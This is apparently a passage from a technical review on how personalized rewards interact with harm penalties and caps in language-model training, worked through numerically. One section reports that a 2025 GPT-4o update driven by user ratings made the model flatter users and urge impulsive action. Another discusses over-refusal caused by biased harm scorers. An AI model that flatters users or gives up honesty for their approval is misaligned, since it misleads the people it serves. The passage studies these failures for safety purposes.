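The errors have very different consequences, however. When SafeCRS misses a violent film, a sensitive user gets less protection than promised but is usually no worse off than without the personal limit, because an ordinary system might have recommended the film too. When a looser limit fails, the model gives an answer that the shared limit would have blocked, and people who never agreed to the change may be harmed. A system that fails a few percent of the time can therefore be a clear improvement for film recommendations but unacceptable for dangerous biology.

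Users who ask for looser limits also have more reason to lie than those who ask for stricter ones. Hardly anyone gains by inventing a phobia of needles, so a system can accept such a request without checking it and let the user withdraw it later. But someone who wants help with an attack could gain by falsely claiming to be a security researcher. The low violation rates in SafeCRS come from conversations in which nobody was trying to deceive the system, so they don't support granting looser limits on a user's word. The experiments with Palette and written descriptions don't fill this gap, because both leave checking users to the provider.

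The evidence therefore favors setting the same minimum limits for everyone and letting users add stricter ones. Letting users loosen the minimum limits would require separate evidence, including tests with false credentials and measurements of how much each permission also loosens limits on other subjects.

Stricter limits can also harm users. For example, a user who once harmed himself might ask the model never to mention the subject. If he later writes that he is in danger, a veto based on his own harm model could block the reply that gives him a crisis line. A parent, an employer or a government could also impose a strict limit on someone who doesn't want it, and use it to withhold information that person needs. A common floor that consists only of prohibitions can't prevent either problem, because adding stricter limits doesn't violate it. The floor would also have to guarantee some replies,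 such as directions to emergency help, that no personal limit can block.

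## How a strong personal preference outweighs a harm penalty

In the painkiller example, a fixed penalty with λ = 1 kept the reckless reply at 3%, but a reward only three points higher brought it back to 42%. A short formula shows when a higher reward outweighs the penalty.

### The odds of a harmful reply

Take a harmful reply h and a safe reply s to the same prompt. Under a fixed penalty, the usual solution formula applies with r_u − λ·c as the reward. Dividing one reply's probability by the other's cancels Z(x) and leaves the odds of the harmful reply:

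π(h|x)/π(s|x) = π_ref(h|x)/π_ref(s|x) · exp((g_u − λΔc)/β).

Here g_u = r_u(x,h) − r_u(x,s) is the user's preference gap, the extra reward for the harmful reply, and Δc = c(x,h) − c(x,s) is the extra harm. In the painkiller example with λ = 1, the preference gap between the reckless and careful replies and the harm penalty are both 3. They cancel, so the careful reply stays 14 times as likely as the reckless one, as in the reference model.

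Now suppose the model has only these two replies to choose from and the reference model gives the harmful one 1% of the time. With β = 1 and a penalty λΔc of 5, the formula gives these probabilities of the harmful reply:

| Preference gap g_u | No penalty | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 60% | 1% |
| 8 | 97% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 60% |

The penalty offsets five points of preference for every user, so a user with a gap of 10 faces the same risk with the penalty as a user with a gap of 5 does without it. The harmful reply becomes more likely than the safe one at a gap of about 9.6, which is the penalty of 5 plus 4.6, the natural logarithm of the reference model's 99-to-1 odds. A developer who tested the system only on users with mild preferences would measure harmful replies 0.02% of the time and think the penalty was more than large enough.

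Changing β doesn't solve the problem. Halving it to 0.5 doubles the exponent. This cuts the risk from 0.02% to 0.0003% for a gap of 1 but raises it from 17% to 80% for a gap of 8. Optimizing harder in this way makes the system safer for users whose gap is below the penalty and more dangerous for users whose gap is above it. Raising β to 2 lowers the risk for a gap of 8 to 4%, but the model also adapts less to everyone's harmless preferences.

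The developer could instead raise the penalty. For a user with a preference gap of 10, the developer needs a penalty of 12.3 to keep the probability of the harmful reply below 0.1%. By the exact-penalty argument, a rectified penalty could be that high without affecting users with harmless tastes. But its weight would still have to be large enough for the user with the largest gap, so the developer has to know how large preference gaps can get.

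### Where large gaps come from

Some reward gaps reflect what a user really wants. A man in severe pain may want permission to take more painkillers far more than he wants good advice, and a reward model that predicts his choices should capture that preference. But the Bradley–Terry formula infers the gap from how consistently he chooses, which is only loosely related to how much he cares. Someone who slightly prefers blunt replies but picks them every time gets a larger gap than someone who cares deeply but occasionally chooses otherwise.

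No user makes enough choices to establish a reward gap of 8. A user with that gap would pick the safe reply about once in 3,000 comparisons, and a user with a gap of 10 about once in 22,000, but the PRISM users had about six dialogues each. A learned gap this large is extrapolated from the data, yet the harm penalty has to outweigh it as if it had been measured.

Small samples also make perfect consistency more common. Suppose a user prefers the riskier kind of reply 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1. In four comparisons, he has a 32% chance of picking it every time. If he does, his choices set no upper limit on his gap, so its learned size depends on when training stops and on how strongly the method pulls his reward toward zero or toward other users' rewards.

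Rescaling rewards during training can turn a small gap into a large one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, has the model write several replies to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that reply.

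Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, adapt this method to users with different tastes. Their version, P-GRPO, sorts users into preference groups and keeps a running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all the rewards seen so far for each group p. The advantage is then

(reward − μ_p)/(σ_p + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The purpose is to keep common or easily satisfied preferences from dominating training. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, P-GRPO picked the next film a user watched two to four percentage points more often than GRPO did. The benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to groups at random.

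P-GRPO has no harm term, but a developer might add one by subtracting λ·c after the normalization. Suppose the users in one group rate all replies equally, except for a harmful kind that the model writes 1% of the time and that they rate slightly higher. The standard deviation is then about a tenth of the difference in ratings, so the normalized gap is about 10, however small the original difference was. If that difference was 0.2, a penalty of 5 would keep harmful replies to 0.008% of the model's output without normalization, but with normalization they would make up 60%.

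The true figure would be lower, because the standard deviation σ_p grows as the harmful reply becomes more common. If σ_p always matched the current model, the harmful reply would settle at about 3%, still over 300 times the rate without normalization. P-GRPO averages over the whole training history, so σ_p would lag behind the current model.

The developer can avoid this by subtracting the harm score before normalizing the combined reward, so that the division scales the preference and the penalty by the same factor. The same order is needed in ordinary GRPO, which also divides by a standard deviation. P-GRPO's warm-up period for groups with few rewards only guards against unreliable estimates. It doesn't help when users really do rate most replies alike, which makes σ_p small. In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues say consistent behavior may be preferable to personalization in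 safety-critical applications.

### How large a shared penalty must be

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) work out how large a shared penalty must be for every user to prefer safe behavior. They study users who want different things but agree on what is unsafe. At each step, a user's reward is a personal part, r_user, plus a shared part, which is −K for an unsafe action and zero otherwise. Users compare trajectories, which are sequences of L steps.

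Their condition is

K > 2L · max|r_user|.

Let m be the largest absolute value of any personal reward. A safe trajectory earns at least −L·m, and an unsafe one earns at most L·m − K because it includes at least one unsafe action. Every safe trajectory therefore earns more than every unsafe one if K is greater than 2L·m. If everyone ranks trajectories this way, a single reward model trained on unlimited pooled comparisons does too.

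For a single reply, L is 1, so K must exceed 2m, the largest gap any user could have. In a conversation of 20 replies that each earn up to m, K must exceed 40m, because many small gains can together outweigh one penalty.

Meeting the condition ensures that users rank safe behavior higher, but if K only just exceeds the gap, the optimized model still gives the harmful reply almost as often as the reference model does. Kim and colleagues add further terms to the penalty in their SafeDPO formula for this reason.

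Lin and Brown didn't meet their own condition on K in the experiments. They set K to 10 because larger values made it much harder for the simulated agents to explore. In two of their tasks, personal rewards reach 1 per step and people compare segments of 16 and 64 steps, so K would have to exceed 32 in one task and 128 in the other. The good results they report with K = 10 suggest that the worst case is rare in these tasks, but Lin and Brown didn't test much stronger preferences.

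### When the safety signal contains other people's tastes

The next step for Lin and Brown is to reuse the crowd's shared safety standard in a new task. The new task has its own reward, r_new, which ignores safety, just as a personal reward can. The obvious approach is to learn a single reward r̂ from the crowd's comparisons and train on a weighted sum:

(1 − ω)·r_new + ω·r̂.

But r̂ also contains the crowd's preferences about everything else. If one group of users supplies most of the comparisons, its tastes can take over. Lin and Brown prove that the learned ranking matches that group's ranking completely once the group's share of the data exceeds

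(T − 1)/(N + T).

T is the number of possible trajectories, and N is the smallest number of trajectories that the dominant group ranks between any two that users disagree about. With T = 100 and N = 40, a share of 71% is enough. The threshold is never below one half, and it approaches 100% if users disagree about trajectories that the dominant group ranks next to each other.

The proof relies on an earlier result that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled data ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of other options that each one beats. The dominant group's tastes enter the signal that is supposed to represent safety, but they don't overturn a safety standard that everyone shares, because pairs on which everyone agrees keep their order. A higher ω makes the agent safer but also pushes it toward what the majority likes, while a lower ω lets the new reward outweigh both safety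 and the majority's tastes.

To test this, Lin and Brown gave one preference ten times as much data as each of the others. With the weight ω at 0.1, the agent earned high task rewards but broke the safety rules in many tasks. At 0.9, it was safe in every task but did well only in those that matched the majority's preference. Averaged over ten weights from 0.1 to 1, the imbalance lowered the task reward from 1.07 to 0.93, where 1 is the reward earned by an agent trained with the true safety signal. Violations, measured as a share of those committed by an agent that ignored safety, rose from 35% to 45%.

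### Choosing among safe behaviors

Lin and Brown propose combining learned behaviors, which they call skills, instead of adding rewards. Their method has three stages:

1. The encoder from variational preference learning infers a hidden variable z from one user's comparisons.
2. The method learns a policy for each value of z. One version, Safe-VPL, first learns a reward that depends on z and then optimizes it. The other, Safe-CPL, learns the policy directly from the comparisons.
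3. With these policies frozen, a second policy learns which z to use at each step. It is trained only on the new task's reward.

Every user in the crowd avoids unsafe actions, so every skill should avoid them too. The new reward can only choose among the skills, so a large reward for an unsafe action has no effect if no skill performs it. In this respect the method resembles a veto. Lin and Brown prove that the combination is completely safe if each skill is optimal. For imperfect skills, the expected number of violations is at most m·δ/K, where m is the number of skill segments in a trajectory and δ is the largest amount by which any skill's reward falls short of its optimum.

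A large reward could still lead to unsafe behavior under this method if the second policy selects an unusual z that the training data didn't cover. A penalty discourages such values, but a large enough reward can outweigh that penalty too. Lin and Brown therefore also restrict z to within three standard deviations of its average, however large the reward is.

They tested the method on six simulated control environments, in which a ball, an artificial ant, a swimmer or a two-legged cheetah has to move without entering dangerous areas or exceeding a speed limit. These are the averages with equal amounts of data for each preference. Violations are relative to the agent trained only on the task reward:

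| Training | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| True safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Sum with a reward from mixed preferences (ω = 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Sum with a reward from safety-only preferences | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Skills, Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Both versions of the skill method beat the sum that used a reward learned from mixed preferences. They also still performed well when one preference had ten times as much data, with task rewards of 0.92 and 0.91 and violations of 0.03 and 0.04. But the sum that used a safety-only reward did slightly better than either. That reward is the closest in the table to a separate harm model, so the results support keeping safety judgments apart from other preferences at least as much as they support using skills. For a developer who already has safety labels, a plain sum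 may work well as long as no reward is extreme. The skill method is more useful when the only available data are comparisons in which people weighed safety together with other considerations.

The one language experiment is tiny, with a single prompt to talk about a kind of pet and prewritten replies about birds, dogs and cats. Some replies have a harmful sentence attached. The model only chooses between two replies. In the training data, one simulated user supplied 80% of the comparisons and another supplied 20%. They ranked the animals in opposite orders, but both always preferred a safe reply to a harmful one. Rewards in the new tasks were based on two other rankings and ignored safety.

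Training on the task reward alone gave a reward of 0.95 and a harmful choice in 24% of cases. Half of the test pairs contained a harmful reply, so the model chose it in about half of those pairs. A weighted sum with ω = 0.25 barely helped, giving a reward of 0.94 and a harmful choice in 22% of cases. With ω = 0.75 the choices were safe, but the model performed the task poorly. The skill method never chose a harmful reply and earned 0.75. If the harmful sentence is equally likely to be attached to either animal, a perfectly safe model could earn at most 0.75, because it has to ignore the ranking and take the safe reply in half of the test pairs.

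All the preferences in these experiments, including those in the pet task, came from reward functions. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, task performance hardly changed but safety got worse. Real annotators make mistakes and disagree about harm, and Lin and Brown leave open whether a shared safety standard would emerge from the annotators' choices. They sketch an extension to users who tolerate different amounts of harm but don't test it.

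### Limiting what a liked reply can earn

A developer can also transform the personal reward so that extreme values stop mattering. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed replacing a reward r with

u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reward of a reference reply that is good enough for the prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that someone prefers the reply to the reference reply, so u is the logarithm of that probability. It can never exceed zero. Far above the reference reply it is nearly flat, and far below it falls by about one point for each point of reward.

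Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two replies, one that people would prefer to the reference reply 99% of the time and one that they would prefer 99.9% of the time. With raw rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better reply over the other by 10, although few readers would notice a difference between them. With transformed rewards, training multiplies those odds by 1.01.

The transform also changes the meaning of the summed score. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given reply, the sum of the two transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that the reply is good in both ways. A reply that beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities therefore scores higher than one that beats it 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Adding the raw rewards would give both replies the same score, because the second reply's high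 reward on one quality makes up for its low reward on the other.

How well this protects against a strong personal preference depends on where the reference reply lies. The following table returns to the example with β = 1, a penalty of 5 and a harmful reply that the reference model gives 1% of the time. The user's gap is 10 in every row. Rewards are relative to the reference reply:

| Reward of safe reply | Reward of harmful reply | Gap after transform | Harmful replies |
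|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.01% |
| −5 | 5 | 5.0 | 1% |
| −10 | 0 | 9.3 | 43% |
| −20 | −10 | 10.0 | 60% |

If the safe reply is at least as good as the reference reply, the user's preference for the harmful reply adds at most log 2, or about 0.7, to its advantage. But the transform doesn't limit how low a disliked reply can score. If the user dislikes the safe reply strongly enough, nearly the whole gap between the two replies' scores remains, and the harmful reply still wins.

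Wang and colleagues make this less likely by choosing a reference reward that the model can reach. For helpfulness alone, they use the 85th percentile of rewards among replies sampled before optimization. Suppose a developer computes this percentile separately for each user and prompt. If 1% of the sampled replies are harmful, at least 14% are safe and score at or above the reference reward. The transform at most halves the weight of these safe replies relative to the harmful ones. With a penalty of 5, harmful replies then make up less than about 0.1% of the model's output, however large the user's gap is.

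The painkiller example gives a similar result. The curt reply is at the 85th percentile of the man's rewards, so it becomes the reference reply. With λ = 1, the reckless reply has a probability of 0.7%, and no reward, however high, can raise that probability above 0.8%.

This protection depends on harmful replies being rare. If they make up more than 15% of the samples, the reply at the 85th percentile can be harmful, and every safe reply can be far below it. Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful replies to more than half of the test prompts before safety training, would be a poor starting point.

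Wang and colleagues' method of estimating the percentile could also cause problems. They predict the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt and assume that the rewards follow a bell curve, but a user's rewards might look nothing like one. If 99% of replies have a reward of 0 and the harmful 1% have a reward of 100, the formula puts the 85th percentile at about 11, although the true value is 0. All the safe replies are then far below the reference reward, and the harmful reply is back at 85%. Taking the percentile directly from the sampled rewards would avoid this.

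Wang and colleagues used one general reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, both trained on human comparisons from Anthropic. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on the sum of the two transformed rewards and compared it with models trained on weighted sums of the raw rewards. The model trained on transformed rewards more often beat the starting model's median on both qualities, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. Its advantage was greatest when the models had moved far from the reference model. Training on raw rewards also led models to overuse tricks that score well, such as telling people to consult a professional, and the transform reduced this. However, none of these tests included a user who strongly preferred harmful replies.

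The rescaling by Poddar and colleagues limits both likes and dislikes. No preference gap can exceed 1, so a penalty of 5 keeps the harmful reply at 0.02% or less. But the rescaling also compresses harmless preferences. With β = 1, it can raise the odds of a user's favorite harmless reply over his least favorite by a factor of at most 2.7. The developer can make up for this by lowering β. At β = 0.2, the maximum factor rises to 148, and the harmful reply becomes even rarer because the penalty is still larger than any possible gap. A bounded reward can therefore allow strong personalization and still keep the harmful reply rare, as long as the harm model recognizes that reply and gives it a high enough score.

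### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which a reward based on users' approval weakened an existing safeguard in a deployed model. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version on April 28.

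According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user ratings can favor agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

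Suppose the primary signal favors an honest reply over a flattering one by 3 points, and users' ratings favor the flattering one by 4. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the honest reply leads by 1.6 points. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering reply leads by 0.5. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights or reward values.

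OpenAI combined feedback from many users to train one model for all of them, so the ratings weren't a personal reward. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, puts the number of weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI doesn't describe its primary signal as a separate harm model, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this case how much of the problem came from the ratings. The case does show that a developer can upset the balance between rewards without noticing, even with extensive testing.

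OpenAI's tests failed for a reason that also applies to personal rewards. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went by the positive results. Users' approval had shaped the model, so their approval was a poor check on whether the model had become too sycophantic. Testing whether each person likes their own personalized model would have the same weakness, and the results would look best for users whose strong preferences had outweighed the harm penalty.

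## One multiplier and threshold for everyone, or one per user

A strong preference can outweigh a fixed harm penalty more easily than a cap on average harm, because the cap's multiplier adjusts to the reward. With personal rewards, the developer has to decide whose replies to include in the average. A cap on the average across all users can leave some of them almost unprotected.

### Averaging over all users or for each one

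Let F_u be user u's objective, which is the average personal reward minus the KL penalty, and let C_u be the average harm score of the replies this user receives. Under a pooled cap, the developer maximizes the average of F_u over all users, subject to

average of C_u over all users ≤ τ.

This is ordinary constrained RLHF with the user treated as part of the prompt. The dual derivation for a harm cap applies unchanged and gives a single multiplier λ for everyone.

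Applying the same cap to each user instead requires C_u ≤ τ for every user u. If the model can respond differently to each user, the problem splits into one per user, and the same derivation gives each user a multiplier λ_u. Personal caps replace τ with a threshold τ_u for each user, which changes the value of λ_u but not the derivation.

To compare these rules, give a harmful reply a harm score of 1 and a safe reply a score of 0, so that average harm is simply the share of harmful replies. The reference model gives the harmful reply 10% of the time, and β = 1. Two users send equally many prompts. One is indifferent between the two replies, and the other is eager for the harmful one, which has 4 points more reward for him. The odds of the harmful reply are then

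(1/9) · exp(g_u − λ_u),

where g_u is 0 for the indifferent user and 4 for the eager one. The rules give these harm rates:

| Rule | Multipliers (indifferent, eager) | Indifferent user | Eager user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0, 0 | 10% | 86% | 48% |
| Pooled cap of 5% | 4.02, 4.02 | 0.2% | 9.8% | 5% |
| Cap of 5% per user | 0.75, 4.75 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One λ that keeps both within 5% | 4.75, 4.75 | 0.1% | 5% | 2.5% |
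| Personal caps of 1% and 10% | 2.40, 4.00 | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |

The pooled cap gives nearly the whole allowance of harm to the eager user, whose harm rate is almost twice the cap. If each user is instead capped at 5%, the odds of harm must be 1 to 19, which requires λ_u = g_u + 0.75. The multiplier then rises by one point for each extra point of the user's preference for harm and cancels it, so that preference no longer affects the user's harm rate.

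But the cap per user also raises the indifferent user's harm rate from 0.2% to 5%, although he gains no reward from harmful replies. The KL penalty pulls the model toward the reference model's 10%, and the cap stops it only at 5%. Giving both users the eager user's multiplier avoids this. The only downside for the indifferent user here is more drift from the reference model, but with a graded harm score the higher multiplier could also make his replies blander. A developer could compromise by setting a minimum multiplier for everyone and raising it only for users who would otherwise exceed the cap.

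### Who gains and who is exposed

The eager user's objective is 0.39 under the pooled cap and 0.18 under the cap per user. The indifferent user's is −0.10 under the pooled cap and −0.02 under the cap per user. The pooled cap favors the eager user because it gives the allowance to whoever gets the most reward from it. The users' combined objective is higher under the pooled cap, and it cannot be lower, because any pair of models that meets the cap for each user also meets it on average.

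That argument holds only if one user's reward points are worth as much as another's, and learned rewards don't justify that assumption. Suppose two users have the same taste for the harmful reply, but one reward model scores the gap at 2 and the other at 4 because the second user's recorded choices happened to be more consistent. A pooled cap of 5% then gives them harm rates of 1.3% and 8.7%. A user could also exploit the rule by exaggerating their preferences.

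An individual's protection also depends on who else uses the service. If eager users make up one in ten users instead of one in two, the same pooled cap allows them a harm rate of 39%. If one user in 20 has a preference gap of 10 and the others are indifferent, that user's harm rate is 97%, while average harm is still exactly 5%. This is safety compensation between people, in which low harm rates for some users offset high rates for others, so attracting more users with harmless tastes weakens the limit on everyone else.

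Whether the developer should cap the average across all users or each user's own average depends partly on whom the replies harm. If each harmful reply does a little damage to the public, such as by adding to spam, the total matters more than which user asked for it, and a pooled cap limits the total. If the harm falls on the user, as with the painkiller, other people's safe replies don't make up for his overdose. Harm to third parties can also justify a cap per user, because a hundred answers to one stalker can do more damage than one answer each to a hundred curious people.

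*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers another way to understand the separate multipliers. A designer who maximizes total welfare while limiting how much any individual loses is in effect maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with extra weight on those who need protection. Similarly, a higher λ_u puts extra weight on the harm that one user's replies do. The designer's best achievable total welfare falls as the guaranteed minimums rise, and each equal increase lowers it by at least as much as the one before.

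### Maximizing one group's reward with a floor for another

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a problem with the same structure. They maximize the average reward of a target population, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average reward of a protected group at or above a minimum. Each group's reward comes from its own comparisons of the same pairs of replies. If the target population is a single user and the protected group's reward is the negative of the harm score, the minimum becomes a harm cap for that user.

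Their method fits both reward functions and then searches for the multiplier. A cautious version raises the floor by ε₂, a bound on the error in the protected group's reward. It then repeatedly halves the range of possible multipliers and returns the end of the range that meets the raised floor. If that bound holds, the resulting model also meets the original floor.

In their analysis, the amount by which the model can miss the floor depends on errors in the protected group's reward and on how long the search runs, but not on errors in the target population's reward. An error of at most ε₁ in the target's reward adds at most ε₁²/(2β) to the loss in the objective, which is 0.125 when β = 1 and ε₁ = 0.5. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result, in which the possible shortfall in safety grows only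 with the safety model's error.

This is encouraging for personal rewards, which are usually inaccurate. A user whose reward model is trained on only a few comparisons may get replies that suit him poorly, but the search still measures how harmful those replies are and raises his multiplier if they are too harmful. This protects against harm only if the shared harm model is accurate on the replies his reward favors.

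For each prompt in the Safe RLHF project's data, the method in Latham and Moharrami's experiment adjusted the probabilities of two stored replies to maximize a learned safety score while keeping a learned helpfulness score at or above a floor. They set the floor 70% of the way from the reference score to the highest achievable one. On the training data, the average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. On test data, helpfulness was −0.629, just above the floor of −0.647. The experiment tests the calculation but not the protection of a group, and they acknowledge that separate labels for safety and helpfulness represent two criteria, not two populations.

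### A user with 30 comparisons and unusual questions

Suppose a user keeps venomous snakes and mostly asks about bites, venom and antivenom. He has compared 30 pairs of replies. The conditions for Latham and Moharrami's guarantee would be hard to meet for him.

The most basic problem is that comparisons don't fix a reward's zero point, so the snake keeper's 30 comparisons couldn't support an absolute cap on a personal harm score. They are also too few to learn the score itself, because the features in Latham and Moharrami's experiment have 768 dimensions and 30 comparisons can constrain at most 30 of them.

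A shared harm model avoids both difficulties if safe and unsafe labels fix its zero point, but few of those labels are likely to concern snakes. Han (2026) shows in *Safety as a Budget* that if such a model overstates the average harm rate by b, a controller that settles at a cap of τ holds the true rate at τ − b. With a cap of 5%, understating the snake keeper's harm rate by 4 percentage points would let the true rate reach 9%. Overstating it by more than 5 points would make the cap impossible to meet, so his multiplier would climb to its maximum and probably make the language model refuse ordinary questions about snakes.

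Han found this kind of failure in a small vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Training capped harmful replies to dangerous prompts and refusals of harmless ones at 10% each. The automatic scorer put the refusal rate at 18% when the labeled rate was 2%, so training pushed the model to refuse less, and the cap on harm had little effect. Correcting the average scores with labeled replies fixed this. On test prompts, 8.9% of replies were harmful without caps, 7.6% with uncorrected caps and 4.8% with corrected ones. About 200 labels reduced the scorer's bias on each question to about 0.01. Repeating that for each of 1,000 users' harm scores would take 200,000 labels.

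Huang and colleagues avoid an absolute threshold by requiring the trained model to beat the reference model's average safety score by a set margin, so the unknown zero point cancels. Latham and Moharrami point out that this is a different constraint from an absolute threshold. If the reference model gives harmful advice to an ordinary user 10% of the time and to the snake keeper 50% of the time, a required improvement of 5 percentage points lowers the first rate to 5% but the second only to 45%.

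The guarantee also holds only on average over a known set of prompts. If the developer sets λ_u using ordinary prompts, where the reference model's harm rate is 10%, the formula λ_u = g_u + 0.75 gives a rate of 5%. On the snake keeper's prompts, where the reference rate is 50%, the same multiplier gives 32%, whatever his preference gap. Reducing the rate to 5% on his prompts would require λ_u = g_u + 2.94.

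The developer could calibrate on his own prompts, but 30 of them are too few to confirm the result. Even if the model answered all 30 safely, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate would be 9.5%. Confirming a rate below 5% would take 59 safe replies to 59 different prompts. Sampling many replies to the same 30 prompts would measure the harm rate on those prompts precisely without showing how the model handles his next question.

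Finally, some model must be able to meet the cap with room to spare. If the harm model counts every possible reply as harmful for more than 5% of the snake keeper's prompts, no multiplier can bring his rate down to 5%. The cautious method checks for this by choosing the reply with the best protected-group score for every prompt. If even those replies don't clear the raised floor, it stops and reports that it can't certify a solution. A pooled cap would hide the problem because other users' safe replies would offset his harmful ones.

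A common cap can also be achievable but impractical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) set the same cost limit for six simulated robot tasks, although researchers usually adapt the limit to each task. In two of the tasks, every method's reward fell to nearly zero. The snake keeper might get a model that meets the cap by telling him nothing useful. That would support improving the harm model for his subject, or adding a fallback such as directing him to a poison center, more than it would support raising his cap.

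### What users with different tolerances agree on

Personal caps need a source for τ_u. One idea is to infer safety limits from what a crowd of users prefers, and Lin and Brown extend their analysis to users who share a harm function but tolerate different amounts of harm. They reason that all users reject behavior whose total harm exceeds even the most tolerant user's limit. The crowd's consensus is therefore only

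total harm ≤ max_u τ_u.

If 999 users accept a harm rate of 1% and one accepts 20%, the consensus limit is the maximum, 20%. Adding users can raise this limit but never lower it, and Lin and Brown note that a larger crowd is more likely to include people with inconsistent safety criteria. They call their discussion heuristic. Even this loose consensus may be too optimistic, because each user in their formula weighs harm against reward and could still prefer a very harmful option if its reward was high enough.

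Requiring everyone's consent has the opposite effect. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how many questions it takes to find a decision, possibly a random choice among options, that meets each person's acceptability limit. If all the limits concern the same harm rate, the decision must meet the strictest one. With tolerances of 1%, 5% and 20%, unanimity gives a cap of 1%, while the consensus that Lin and Brown describe gives 20%. A shared harm function therefore doesn't determine a shared threshold, and the developer still has to choose and justify one.

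Users could be asked directly for their limits, but hardly anyone could say whether a harm rate of 2% was acceptable but 3% was not. If a user could answer such questions reliably, seven yes-or-no questions would locate a limit between 0 and 10% to within 0.1 percentage points. The work on unanimous decisions also deliberately leaves out strategic answers. These are less of a problem if users may only tighten the common cap, so that each user's limit is the smaller of τ and τ_u.

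A cap on the total harm in a conversation can also fail when the system switches policies partway through. Lin and Brown describe a task with two steps and a limit of 1 on total harm. One policy causes harm of 1 in the first step only, and the other causes harm of 1 in the second step only. Each meets the limit, but a system that switches from the first policy to the second after one step causes harm of 2. The same could happen if a service changed a user's personal model halfway through a conversation. Keeping one policy for the whole conversation prevents this but makes the system less flexible. A veto on each harmful reply still works after a switch, because none of the policies ever gives a harmful reply.

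### Guarantees for a thousand users

Suppose the developer has a 95% guarantee for each of 1,000 users. Each guarantee can fail with a probability of up to 5%, so the expected number of users who exceed the cap could be as high as 50. If each guarantee had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that no user exceeded the cap would be practically zero.

To be 95% confident about all 1,000 users together, the developer can divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among them, so that each guarantee fails at most 0.005% of the time. This method uses the union bound, which holds whether or not the failures are independent. If a model passes only when every sampled reply is safe, the required sample rises from 59 replies per user to 194, or 194,000 in all. The longer test also rejects more good models. A model with a true harm rate of 1% passes the 59-reply test 55%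 of the time but the 194-reply test only 14% of the time. Tests that allow a few harmful replies would reject fewer good models but need larger samples.

The number of users matters less if the problem is learning harm scores from comparisons. Latham and Moharrami's error bound grows with the square root of

(d + log(number of reward models/δ))/N,

apart from constants, where d is the number of features, δ is the allowed chance of failure and N is the number of comparisons. With 768 features, going from one personal harm model to 1,000 increases the bound by less than half a percent. Learning from 30 comparisons instead of 74,000, the size of their training set, increases it about 50 times, even before counting the many directions in which 30 comparisons give no information.

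Sharing one harm model therefore helps a great deal, because every user benefits from all the labels. A single bound on the harm model's error also covers every user's model at once, so the developer doesn't have to divide the allowed error by 1,000. But if that bound fails, many users may exceed the cap together. The expected number of failed guarantees could still be 50, but because of a 5% chance that all 1,000 fail together rather than scattered individual failures.

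Such failures could also mostly affect one group, such as people who write in a dialect that the harm model scores inaccurately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety rule restricts, who defines it and whether it suppresses some populations disproportionately. A developer who uses separate multipliers could publish harm rates and multipliers by group. Unusually high multipliers would show which users' preferences the harm model overrides most, but not whether it is right to override them.

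### Cheaper ways to set each user's multiplier

Running full constrained training for every user, with the multiplier changing along the way, would take a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues instead calculate the multiplier first, from stored scores of the reference model's replies, much as Chittepu and colleagues do in LARA. They then simulate choices between replies using the combined score, reward plus λ times safety, and train the language model on those choices with direct preference optimization. They call this one-shot because the language model trains only once, on a fixed objective. In their experiment with Alpaca-7B, they stored 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated multipliers for eight safety margins. The safety gains predicted from the stored scores closely matched those of the trained models, which nearly met the required margins. They used one general reward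 throughout.

With personal rewards, the developer could again reuse the stored replies and harm scores, but would need 128,000 new reward scores per user in an experiment the size of Huang and colleagues'. Those scores would take little computation if each personal reward is a weighted sum of shared features, as in Park and colleagues' method, but a lot if a large network has to read every reply again.

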